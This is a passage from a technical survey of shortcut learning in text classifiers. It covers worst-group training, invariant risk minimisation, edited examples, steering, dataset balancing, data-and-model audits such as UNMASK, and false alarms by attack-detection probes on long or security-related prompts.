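Every probe flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding prompts. Like the texts in NotInject, these questions resemble attacks in vocabulary and subject, but the results don't show which words or ideas caused the false positives. The large language models that Google tested as classifiers also flagged the security questions more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when instructed to look for attacks, flagged 14.1% of the security questions and 0.3% of the ordinary prompts.

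The long prompts allow a firmer conclusion, because some probes differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. The probes in the first two rows use the same kind of linear score, trained in the same way. Averaging the score over the whole prompt gave 0.5% false alarms, while taking the highest value of a running average gave 13.6%. A longer prompt has more chances to produce one high value. If each token of a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, the probability of a false alarm on a prompt of n tokens would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

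A classifier can fail on long prompts without relying on a spurious word. Even if software code looks no more like an attack in a long prompt than in a short one, a rule that works for a thousand tokens can fail for a million. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag long inputs too readily, but in their results the attention probe never flagged a harmless long input. It also missed most of the long prompts it should have flagged, so the absence of false positives reflects a weak signal rather than an ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

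The researchers chose the probe with ten-token windows for further study, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini. Its 1.2% rate came from a test that attached repositories to real requests until the prompts almost filled Gemini's input limit. Most users send much less, so the test did not measure the rate on real long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on the lengthened prompts achieved about the same rate but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

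## What changes when the model is given more than labels

Labelled text from the setting where a classifier will be used, such as OpenAI's production data, helps most against shortcuts, but developers often have too little of it. Researchers have therefore tried supplying other information: which group an example belongs to, which source it came from, how an edit changes its label, or which features to ignore. If a classifier stops using a shortcut after being given one of these kinds of information, the experiment also shows that the labels alone had not provided that information.

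### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. A developer who knows which examples contain a suspected feature can instead minimise the loss on the group where the model does worst, which Ye and colleagues write as

max over groups *g* of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x in *g*]

In the forum example, standard training favoured the word "immigrants" because the one-word rule made fewer errors overall than the genuine signal of hostility. But that rule has a worst-group error of 100%. The hostility signal is wrong for 20% of posts. If it is wrong equally often in every group, its worst-group error is also 20%, so the new objective favours it.

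The best-known version is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). During training, it gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. A simpler method discards examples until all groups are the same size. In the forum data, this would leave 50 posts per group. The word would then appear in half of the hateful posts and half of the harmless ones, but the method would discard 800 of the 1,000 posts.

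In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found a way to keep the other posts. They train a model on all the data in the standard way, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. The table compares BERT's accuracy under four methods. In MultiNLI, the groups combine the label with the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never".

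| Method | Group labels used | CivilComments: worst group | CivilComments: average | MultiNLI: worst group | MultiNLI: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 55.6% | 92.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Held-out data, for tuning | 69.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and held-out data | 69.9% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out data | 70.1% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 82.1% |

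On CivilComments, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points but lowered average accuracy by 4.9 points, adding about 49 errors per 1,000 comments. The identity labels may have contributed little to the gain. Balancing the groups also gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, and Koh and colleagues had already achieved a gain of similar size with DistilBERT by doing only that. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough.

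MultiNLI is a better test of what group labels add, because its three labels are already about equally common. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered the average by 1.4. Training the whole model on a group-balanced subset reached only 68.9% on the worst group, which suggests that the discarded examples help a model learn useful features even though they carry the spurious correlation.

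### Features a model has but does not use

Replacing the last layer can help only if the earlier layers already represent the genuine signal. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. A model trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 94% on pictures with a plain grey background. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

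They also tested composite images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, the kind of data on which Shah and colleagues had found an extreme simplicity bias. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network used only the digit and scored 0% on images whose halves disagreed. On two of the three datasets, a new last layer fitted to balanced examples still recovered the harder feature well. It did worse on the third, which paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks and had the largest difference in difficulty between the two features. Recovery worked well there too once the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images.

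These are image models, but Chew and colleagues got a similar result by retraining only RoBERTa's final layer. Simplicity bias therefore seems to affect a network's decisions more than its internal features, as long as the training data contains a few counterexamples.

### How much group information is needed

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for its training examples. It trains one model in the standard way, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the forum data, these would include the harmless posts with "immigrants". On CivilComments, it came within a point of the best worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy by only one point. But developers still need some group labels to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all such methods use group labels this way, and argue that anyone who has them should also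 train on them.

Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, use only counts of words and labels. They call a word biased if it occurs at least three times in the training data and at least 80% of the examples containing it have the same label. In their main dataset, of paired Chinese questions, 27% of the words were biased, and 41% of the training examples contained at least one biased word. They give these examples less weight in training, and report better accuracy on adversarial tests with little harm to ordinary accuracy.

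Many of those words may appear mostly with one label by chance. If two labels are equally common, a word that occurs in three examples has a 25% chance of having the same label in all of them. A word that occurs in five examples has a 37.5% chance of having the same label in at least four. Giving less weight to examples that contain such words wastes data, although models can also learn from accidental patterns.

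Methods that use groups also depend on a person or program choosing the right ones. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, form groups automatically by checking whether a candidate feature is present and whether the label agrees with it. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested CivilComments classifiers on 72 groups, made up of the usual 16 and another 56 defined by pairs of identities. Worst-group accuracy fell for every method, including Group DRO with full knowledge of the eight identities. Some of this drop is expected, because adding groups can lower the minimum but never raise it, and small groups give noisier results. Even so, a classifier that does acceptably on comments about women and on comments about Muslims can still do badly on comments about Muslim women.

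### Using differences between sources

Sometimes a developer can't name the shortcut but knows where each text came from. An environment is a part of the training data with its own source or way of collection. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses these divisions to look for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. Its ideal form searches for a representation Φ and a final classifier *w* that

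minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where *w* is also the best classifier for Φ within each environment *e*

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*. This is too hard to solve directly, so Grunenwald and colleagues used the common approximation

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

In this version, Φ gives the classifier's scores and *w* is a single number that multiplies them all. If scaling every score slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to *w* is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty. λ sets the penalty's weight.

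In the Amazon experiment, an inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Suppose the genuine signal matches the label 80% of the time in both. In the pooled data, the word and the signal each match the label 80% of the time, so a classifier that uses only one of them does best by giving the label it indicates a score of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The average loss is the same either way, so standard training does not favor the genuine signal.

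For the genuine signal, 1.39 is the best score in each environment, so the penalty is zero. For the inserted word, 1.39 is too high in the first environment, where the best score is 0.85, and too low in the second, where it is 2.20. The slopes are 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) ≈ 0.139 and 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) ≈ −0.139, and their squares add up to about 0.038. With λ at 100, the penalty is 3.8, compared with a combined loss of 1.0 across the two environments. IRM therefore rejects the inserted word without anyone having identified it as a shortcut.

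Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on Amazon book reviews, news articles sorted into four topics, and film plots labelled thriller or romance. For each dataset, they created one shortcut from the label, one through a hidden common cause and one through selection. In the final test, they completely reversed the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

| Data and origin of the shortcut | Familiar test: standard | Familiar test: IRM | Reversed test: standard | Reversed test: IRM |
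|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, from the label | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Reviews, common cause | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Reviews, selection | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| News, from the label | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| News, common cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| News, selection | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Film plots, from the label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
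| Film plots, common cause | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Film plots, selection | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points on the reversed tests and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 on the familiar ones. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut fails in use. Based on these figures, IRM is more accurate overall on a mixture of familiar and reversed texts once the reversed texts make up about 4% of the mixture in the most favourable case (film plots, from the label) and 36% in the least favourable (news, selection).

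IRM requires the shortcut to vary in strength between training environments. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the two environments identical, IRM behaved like standard training. A small difference was often enough to start reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut, and larger differences generally helped more.

They then tried naturally occurring text, using biographies labelled by profession. They paired professions held mostly by men with professions held mostly by women. They deliberately made the environments different, choosing biographies so that gender matched this pattern 99% of the time in one, 80% in the other and never in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.4% with standard training to 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are hard to tell apart, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

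### Why natural sources help less

*Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) argues that text suits invariant risk minimization (IRM) because it already comes from distinct sources such as encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles. Results with natural sources have been weaker, however. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM over standard training in the WILDS benchmark. They also describe a 2021 study of MultiNLI by Dranker and colleagues, in which IRM helped little when the environments were the corpus's own genres, but helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

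These findings fit the theory. Fiction and telephone calls differ in many ways, but if crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both, "not" may signal contradiction equally often in each. IRM would then treat the artifact as a stable feature. Differences between sources can also make the genuine signal look unstable. If one website labels insults as abuse and another doesn't, the relation between an insult and the label changes, which could lead IRM to discard it. In film plots, where the label influences the text, Grunenwald and colleagues' argument for IRM also requires label proportions to stay fixed across environments. Those proportions can differ between real sources, as they did between the Wikipedia and news comments that Kivlichan and colleagues compared.

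The controlled experiments also applied IRM to a simple model. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT and trained only a final layer, so the classifier could do little more than choose weights for existing features. A fully fine-tuned model can often fit every training example with high confidence. The slope is then close to zero in every environment, whichever features the model used, so the penalty has almost no effect. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and leave fully fine-tuned models to future work.

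A shortcut that carries some meaning of its own is harder to remove without reducing accuracy elsewhere. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues adapted its data, inserting "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With standard training, accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews and 57.4% when the name pointed to the wrong label. IRM with λ = 100 made the classifier less sensitive to the names, raising accuracy on misleading reviews to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 71.6%. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) kept overall accuracy slightly above standard training but removed only about a fifth of the sensitivity to misleading names.

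### Training on edited examples

Edited examples show how a change in wording affects the label. In the shop's messages, "broken" and "refund" always appeared together, but an edit can separate them. If someone rewrites "My lamp arrived broken, I want a refund" as "My lamp arrived safely, no refund needed", the new message contains "refund" but not "broken", and it is no longer a complaint.

But people who edit texts have habits too, and Gardner and colleagues worked out when edits remove a bias. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain "pizza" are positive. Editors leave the word in place, change other words, and reverse the label in a share *s* of the reviews. The positive share among the edited reviews is then

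0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s

If the edits never change the label, the share stays at 80%. If they always change it, the share drops to 20%, and "pizza" is as informative as before but predicts the opposite label. The share becomes 50% only when *s* is one half. Gardner and colleagues prove a general version of this for data with two labels. The only other solutions are to start with unbiased data or to flip every feature in every text, which would mean adding every missing word.

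They then examined existing edits to two datasets. In BoolQ, the collection of yes/no questions, the median word had an edit sensitivity of 0.429, meaning the answer had changed in about 43% of the edited questions containing it. Many words were significantly associated with "yes" in the original questions, but almost none had that association in the edited ones. In IMDb film reviews, the editors had reversed every label, so the median edit sensitivity was 1.00. The edited reviews had about as many word-label correlations as the originals.

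The half-and-half rule applies to the edited texts alone. If a developer trains on originals and edits together, changing every label combines shares of 80% and 20% for "pizza" into the desired 50%, while changing half the labels gives 65%. Reversing every label is therefore better for words that editors leave alone, but it doesn't help with the words they change. If editors turn praise into criticism by replacing "delicious" with "bland", both words remain strong clues in the combined data.

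The rule also has to hold for each feature separately. Half of all edits could reverse the label even if every edit that inserts "not" reverses it and every edit that changes a name preserves it. Gardner and colleagues' proof assumes that such features are independent, which they admit is unrealistic for language. They offer the result as a guideline and recommend monitoring word counts as edits come in.

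They also doubt that large edited training sets will be free of artifacts. McCoy and colleagues accidentally taught BERT a false rule about passive sentences by adding extra training pairs, which gives that doubt some support.

### Telling the model what to ignore

Annotators can also mark which features matter, and these marks are called rationales. An annotator could mark "D3ath" as the reason for labelling "D3ath to all immigrants" hateful, which would show that the rest of the phrase was not the reason. In UV-DRO, a related method that Ye and colleagues describe, annotators add variables that the dataset did not record but that may explain the labels. Both methods take more work than labelling alone, because annotators must also judge why a label applies.

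A large language model can take this guidance as an instruction. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested this on hospital discharge summaries by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient had any of 16 diseases. They gave the model each summary twice, once with a male gender word and once with a female one. They regard gender as irrelevant to these diagnoses, yet the answer for high blood pressure changed in 284 of 531 summaries (53.5%). The summaries themselves stayed the same, so some of the changes may reflect a clash between the gender word and details in the summary.

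One experiment compared three ways of prompting the model by counting how many of its errors each one corrected and how many of its correct answers each one made wrong.

| Method | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use clinical findings only | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Instruction to be objective and neutral | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
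| Step-by-step reasoning | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |

An instruction can correct a fifth of a model's errors and still lower its accuracy if correct answers far outnumber errors. The published rates imply about 2,200 errors and 15,000 correct answers. The instruction to be objective corrected roughly 460 errors but made 3.6% of the correct answers wrong, or about 540.

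This is weak evidence against instructions in general, because neither instruction mentioned gender and the table measures overall accuracy, not how often the gender word changed an answer. The poor result for step-by-step reasoning may also partly reflect the scoring, which counted a reply as wrong if it did not match one of the permitted answers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tests models on questions about images, includes a more direct prompt that asks the model to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them. But naming a feature in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow the instruction, at least for older models. When Si and colleagues told a version of GPT-3 to classify by word overlap, it used word overlap slightly less often.

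Sakib and colleagues used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their results also don't show how well the largest current models follow such instructions.

### Changing the model's computation

Steering changes a model's computation while it answers, without retraining it. One approach adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity to push it away from an unwanted behaviour. Sakib and colleagues prepared two methods of this kind on 30% of the summaries and tested them on the remaining 70%. The two methods produced net gains of 3 and 19 correct answers, compared with 146 for the researchers' own method.

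That method, Trajectory-Guided Steering, adjusts the final scores for "yes" and "no" without changing the internal activity. It estimates which answer the model favours at each layer, then compares *m*, the preference at an early layer, with the preference at the last layer. If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set amount, it adds 2α*m* to the gap between the two scores, which strengthens the early preference. If an early "yes" has not grown enough, it subtracts the same amount. If the two layers disagree, it does nothing.

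The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on the gender word and only 4.9% of those that occurred with either word, though it does not require anyone to identify gender as the problem. When the researchers pushed every error towards the right answer by a fixed amount, they corrected both kinds at nearly the same rate, so the gender-dependent errors were not simply easier to fix. Most of the sensitivity to gender remained after the method was applied. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure, but only from 25.1% to 21.5% across all 16 diseases, and it rose for two of them.

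Eshuijs and colleagues intervened more directly in a model that classified film reviews. They identified attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that focused on actors' names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching these heads off reduced the effect of the names. The researchers had chosen this shortcut themselves, but somebody using the method on an ordinary classifier would still have to decide whether a head that responds to a word such as "not" is harmful or useful.

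### Whether to remove every correlation

Since each method targets particular features, it might seem safer to remove all correlations between features and labels from the training data. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this is neither possible nor desirable. They begin with a training set of four reviews:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
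| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

As in Eisenstein's balanced restaurant reviews, no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can still memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" means. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misclassify "not very good". Balancing single words therefore leaves two-word shortcuts.

If the word pairs were balanced too, each pair would be positive half the time, and this dataset would contain nothing to learn. Likewise, for longer texts, no model can predict the labels from the text if every combination of words, up to the length of the longest document, is equally common with each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep the meaning.

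Dataset builders often balance their data by filtering out the examples that a model classifies easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, early models scored 47%, but larger ones soon reached 93%. Filtering can still help. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier method had selected as ambiguous, and that was known to produce models that generalise better. They found far fewer significant word-label correlations in it than in a random sample of the same size.

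Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that many correlations reflect knowledge about the world. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume so. A model trained on data in which gifts are equally often welcome and unwelcome could not make that assumption. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add texts with negation, sarcasm and metaphor to the training data, so that a model learns when the usual assumption fails.

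Eisenstein, writing at the same time, also rejects complete balance as a goal. He recommends focusing on correlations between the label and features that could be replaced without changing it, such as actors' names in a film review, because these correlations are the most likely to change between settings. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither balance nor invariance is the right principle for features that the label depends on, such as negation.

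Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest letting models abstain when a text is ambiguous. Their example is a review saying that, to the reviewer's great surprise, the film was different from what they had expected. A version of RoBERTa trained on film reviews classified this as positive with 99.99% confidence. A rule that abstains only at low confidence would not have caught the error, so the model would need training examples for which the correct response is to abstain. They also propose training on fewer labelled examples, or none, to avoid the artifacts of large datasets. But in experiments by Tang and colleagues, a prompt with only four examples was enough for a model to pick up a planted shortcut.

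Schwartz and Stanovsky generally consider balancing training data undesirable, but they make an exception for social biases. Developers have good reason to stop a model from assuming that a nurse is a woman, even if the assumption reflects a real correlation in the world. Schwartz and Stanovsky still expect balancing to be incomplete, because a model can find the same bias in combinations of words that nobody balanced.

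## Audits that examine the data and the model together

An audit has to establish both whether a feature predicts the label in the data and whether the model uses it. Removing a correlation that the model doesn't use may reduce accuracy for no benefit. If the model learned an association during pretraining, as BERT seems to have done with gender in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, deleting labelled examples may not remove it.

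### Separating spurious words from genuine ones

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a second classifier to judge the words that a first one relied on. The first classifier added up a weight for each word, so a large weight was direct evidence that it used the word. On film reviews, 366 words had large weights. They included "enjoyable" and "boring", but also the names of the director Steven Spielberg and the actor Steven Seagal. "Seagal" counted more heavily against a film than "failure".

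To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers looked for natural experiments in the data. For each sentence *s* containing a word *w*, they removed the word and searched for the sentence *s*\* that had the most similar surrounding words but did not contain *w*. With labels of +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, the estimated effect of the word over *N* such sentences is

τ(w) = (1/N) × Σ (y(s) − y(s\*))

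A favourable sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched an unfavourable one with "rare" in place of "refreshing", and this pair adds 2 to the sum. A favourable sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" matched another favourable one about a director called Kevin, and that pair adds nothing.

Small datasets often lack good matches, so the estimate alone is unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore also recorded how close the matches were, and trained the second classifier on this information and 113 to 264 hand-labelled words per dataset. Its area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 on four datasets of reviews and toxic posts, and from 0.70 to 0.74 when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another with a similar task. At 0.66, the classifier ranks a genuine word as more suspicious than a spurious one about a third of the time, so a person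 still has to check the list.

Removing the most suspicious words raised the area under the curve by up to 0.20 on film-review sentences in which such a word pointed to the wrong label, and by up to 0.30 on reviews of Kindle books. Removing them lowered the area by about 0.20 on sentences in which the word pointed to the right label. Those sentences were more common, so overall performance fell.

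The method covers only single words. It also starts from the weights of a very simple model, and a network such as BERT has no single weight for "Spielberg" that an auditor could read.

### Patterns written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates the search for suspicious patterns and adds a test of whether the model uses them. For natural language inference, they showed GPT-4o 5,000 training examples from MultiNLI in batches of 40, with the labels hidden. GPT-4o proposed up to five superficial patterns per batch, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. One pattern was true if the premise contained "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never", "none" or "no". Because each pattern is code, the researchers could run it on every example, and it always returns the same answer for a given example.

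GPT-4o produced 625 candidates. Removing near-identical descriptions left 395. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the ones that failed. This left 301 working patterns. Merging similar patterns that picked out mostly the same examples reduced these to 172.

The program then tested every pattern against each of the three labels, using 70% of the examples. It measured the strength of each association by the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. In the forum example, the odds of hate were 400 to 50 for posts with "immigrants" and 100 to 450 for posts without it, which gives an odds ratio of 36. UNMASK required a ratio of at least 1.5 that was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. This correction limits the expected share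 of false findings among the patterns that pass, and is less strict than the Bonferroni correction used in the word counts. The patterns then had to pass again on the remaining 30% of the examples. The program also discarded patterns that covered over 90% of a label's examples or that predicted the label poorly, and kept the ten with the highest combined scores.

These ten included word overlap, negation and hypothesis length, all of which researchers had already documented. Recovering known patterns is a useful check, but GPT-4o's training data very likely described them, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would find unknown shortcuts in a private dataset. An openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, also found overlap, negation and length, though its final list left out two of the patterns that combine conditions on both sentences.

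### Editing a pattern out of the text

To see whether a model relied on a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at examples where the pattern appeared with a different label than usual. All ten patterns passed this screening because both BERT and RoBERTa chose the usual label too often. But examples that break a pattern may be harder for other reasons, so the researchers then edited the text.

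GPT-4o rewrote each example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The pattern's code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new text without being given the correct label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. The researchers counted the model as using a pattern if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a *p*-value below 0.01. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

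| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Average change for BERT | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both models |
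| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither model |

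By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Having more than two words in common had one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect on BERT, so the strength of a correlation was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

Ravuru and Srivastava present the last row as a strong correlation that neither model exploits, but the evidence for that is weak. BERT's average change of 7.4 points was larger than for the pattern two rows above, which counted as used, but it came from only 27 examples. The researchers estimate that a test this small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. An 80% chance at the 1% significance level would take roughly 120 examples. The code also shows that examples with this pattern almost always have the pattern in the row above, which BERT did count as using. BERT probably also uses this pattern, which is the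 strongest form of the same contrast, and the test was too small to show it.

When GPT-4o edited an example that contained several of the patterns, it removed them together, and the program credited the whole effect to each one. In an example about temples in Nepal, the premise said that both Hindu and Buddhist temples could be pagodas, and the hypothesis denied it, using "neither" and "no one knows". GPT-4o changed these to "cannot" and "unknown" and deleted "all" from the premise, which removed four patterns at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are therefore upper limits on the effect of each pattern.

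The same example shows an error in the other direction. The code for negation lists "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed although the new hypothesis still contained "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" like "not", the test would underestimate BERT's reliance on negation.

Some edits also changed the meaning. A reviewer read 50 of the inference examples and found five such changes, for instance from "never" to "rarely". The researchers call these borderline cases. But if a perfect model's probability fell by 50 points on one edit in ten, the average change would be 5 points, which would exceed the threshold even though the model used no shortcut. Removing shared words causes a similar problem, because the new sentences have to use synonyms. Joshi and colleagues found that pairs with little overlap require different knowledge, so BERT's lower confidence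 may be partly because the examples are harder.

### Identity terms and insults in CivilComments

On CivilComments, UNMASK also selected ten patterns. Six contained identity terms and together covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, all but "male" and "female". A ranking of single words by PMI produced ten insults and no identities. The language model had generated groups of related words, such as names of religions, that a ranking of single words does not bring together.

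Removing any of the ten patterns lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by between 24 and 67 points. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, every pattern except interjections still had a significant effect on BERT.

The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which UNMASK also listed as spurious. Wang and Culotta classed both words as genuine signs of toxicity, and their judgement seems right, because such insults are a large part of what makes a comment abusive. UNMASK has no step where a person decides which patterns should matter, so anyone who used its list without reviewing it would train a classifier to discount insults.

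### Retraining on the patterns

The patterns can replace hand-labelled groups in last-layer retraining. When Ravuru and Srivastava used them this way, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

Much of this gain does not depend on finding identity terms. Retraining with the ten insults from the PMI ranking raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, and retraining with word-based patterns that passed UNMASK's statistical tests raised it to 68.2%. Some of the gain probably comes from balancing the two labels, as in Koh and colleagues' experiment. Testing whether the model relied on the patterns added little here. Retraining with all ten patterns gave 70.7%, only 1.2 points less than with the nine that passed the stricter test, and results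 varied by more than that between runs.

The ranking reversed under another correction method, product of experts. This method fits a small model that sees only the listed patterns, then combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model gains little from learning what the patterns already predict. After training, the main model classifies comments on its own. With this method, the PMI words gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% and UNMASK's patterns gave 66.0%. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding patterns, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities. A platform that mainly wants to avoid silencing people who mention their religion might still prefer UNMASK's patterns.

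Knowing which patterns a model uses does not tell a developer how to remove them, and a correction that works on one task can fail on another. On MultiNLI, retraining BERT's last layer with UNMASK's patterns lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, while product of experts raised it to 71.3%.

### What a null result can mean

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the audit on film reviews, where the ten strongest patterns in each of two datasets were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". BERT used none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test, with average changes of only 0.3 and 0.7 points. They regard this as the correct result because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

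The edits may explain part of this result, because each one had to remove the word without changing the review's sentiment. A review without "terrible" still had to condemn the film in other ways. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, and if a classifier adds up evidence from all of them, removing one would barely change its output. The same classifier could still misclassify "not terrible at all". A fairer test would add the words to reviews with the opposite sentiment.

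Another of their experiments suggests that BERT does depend on something close to these words. When they erased the directions in its internal representation that corresponded to eight of the patterns, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The researchers point out that the erasure may have removed much more than the words themselves. Still, the small effect of the edits doesn't prove that the model ignores the words.

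### Tracing errors to training examples

UNMASK starts from patterns, but an auditor can also start from a single error and ask which training examples caused it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical method that estimates how the loss on a test text would change if training had left out one example:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

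Each ∇ℓ is the direction of change in the model's weights that increases the loss on that text fastest, and *H* describes the curvature of the average training loss. The estimate is large when changes to the same weights strongly affect the loss on both texts. It avoids retraining the model *n* times, but it is only approximate for large networks, whose loss does not have the simple shape that the formula assumes.

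The calculation can easily be done exactly for a classifier whose only feature is the phrase "all immigrants". Its probability of hate is 17/21, or 0.810. Removing one of the 17 hateful examples lowers this to 16/20, or 0.800, while removing one of the four harmless ones raises it to 17/20, or 0.850. A single counterexample therefore has about four times the influence of an example that supports the shortcut. In a dataset with 10,000 contradictions about swimming pools, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so an auditor has to look for what the most influential examples have in common.

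Dataset cartography doesn't have to start from a particular error. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that a model gave to each example's correct label after every pass through the training data. The average of these probabilities is the model's confidence in the example, and their standard deviation is its variability. Suppose the probabilities for a harmless post containing "immigrants" are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over five passes. The average is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.30, which marks the post as ambiguous. A hateful post with the same word might stay at 0.9 throughout and be marked as easy.

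Exceptions to a shortcut should therefore appear among the ambiguous examples, and Gardner and colleagues found few word-label correlations in a set of ambiguous SNLI examples. But if the model never learns an exception, the probability it gives that example's label stays low throughout training, as it would if the label were wrong. A developer who deletes all such examples as labelling errors could remove the texts that contradict the shortcut.

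### Audits of preference data

Developers also train models on human preferences. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Like a classifier, the reward model can learn shortcuts, such as scoring longer responses higher.

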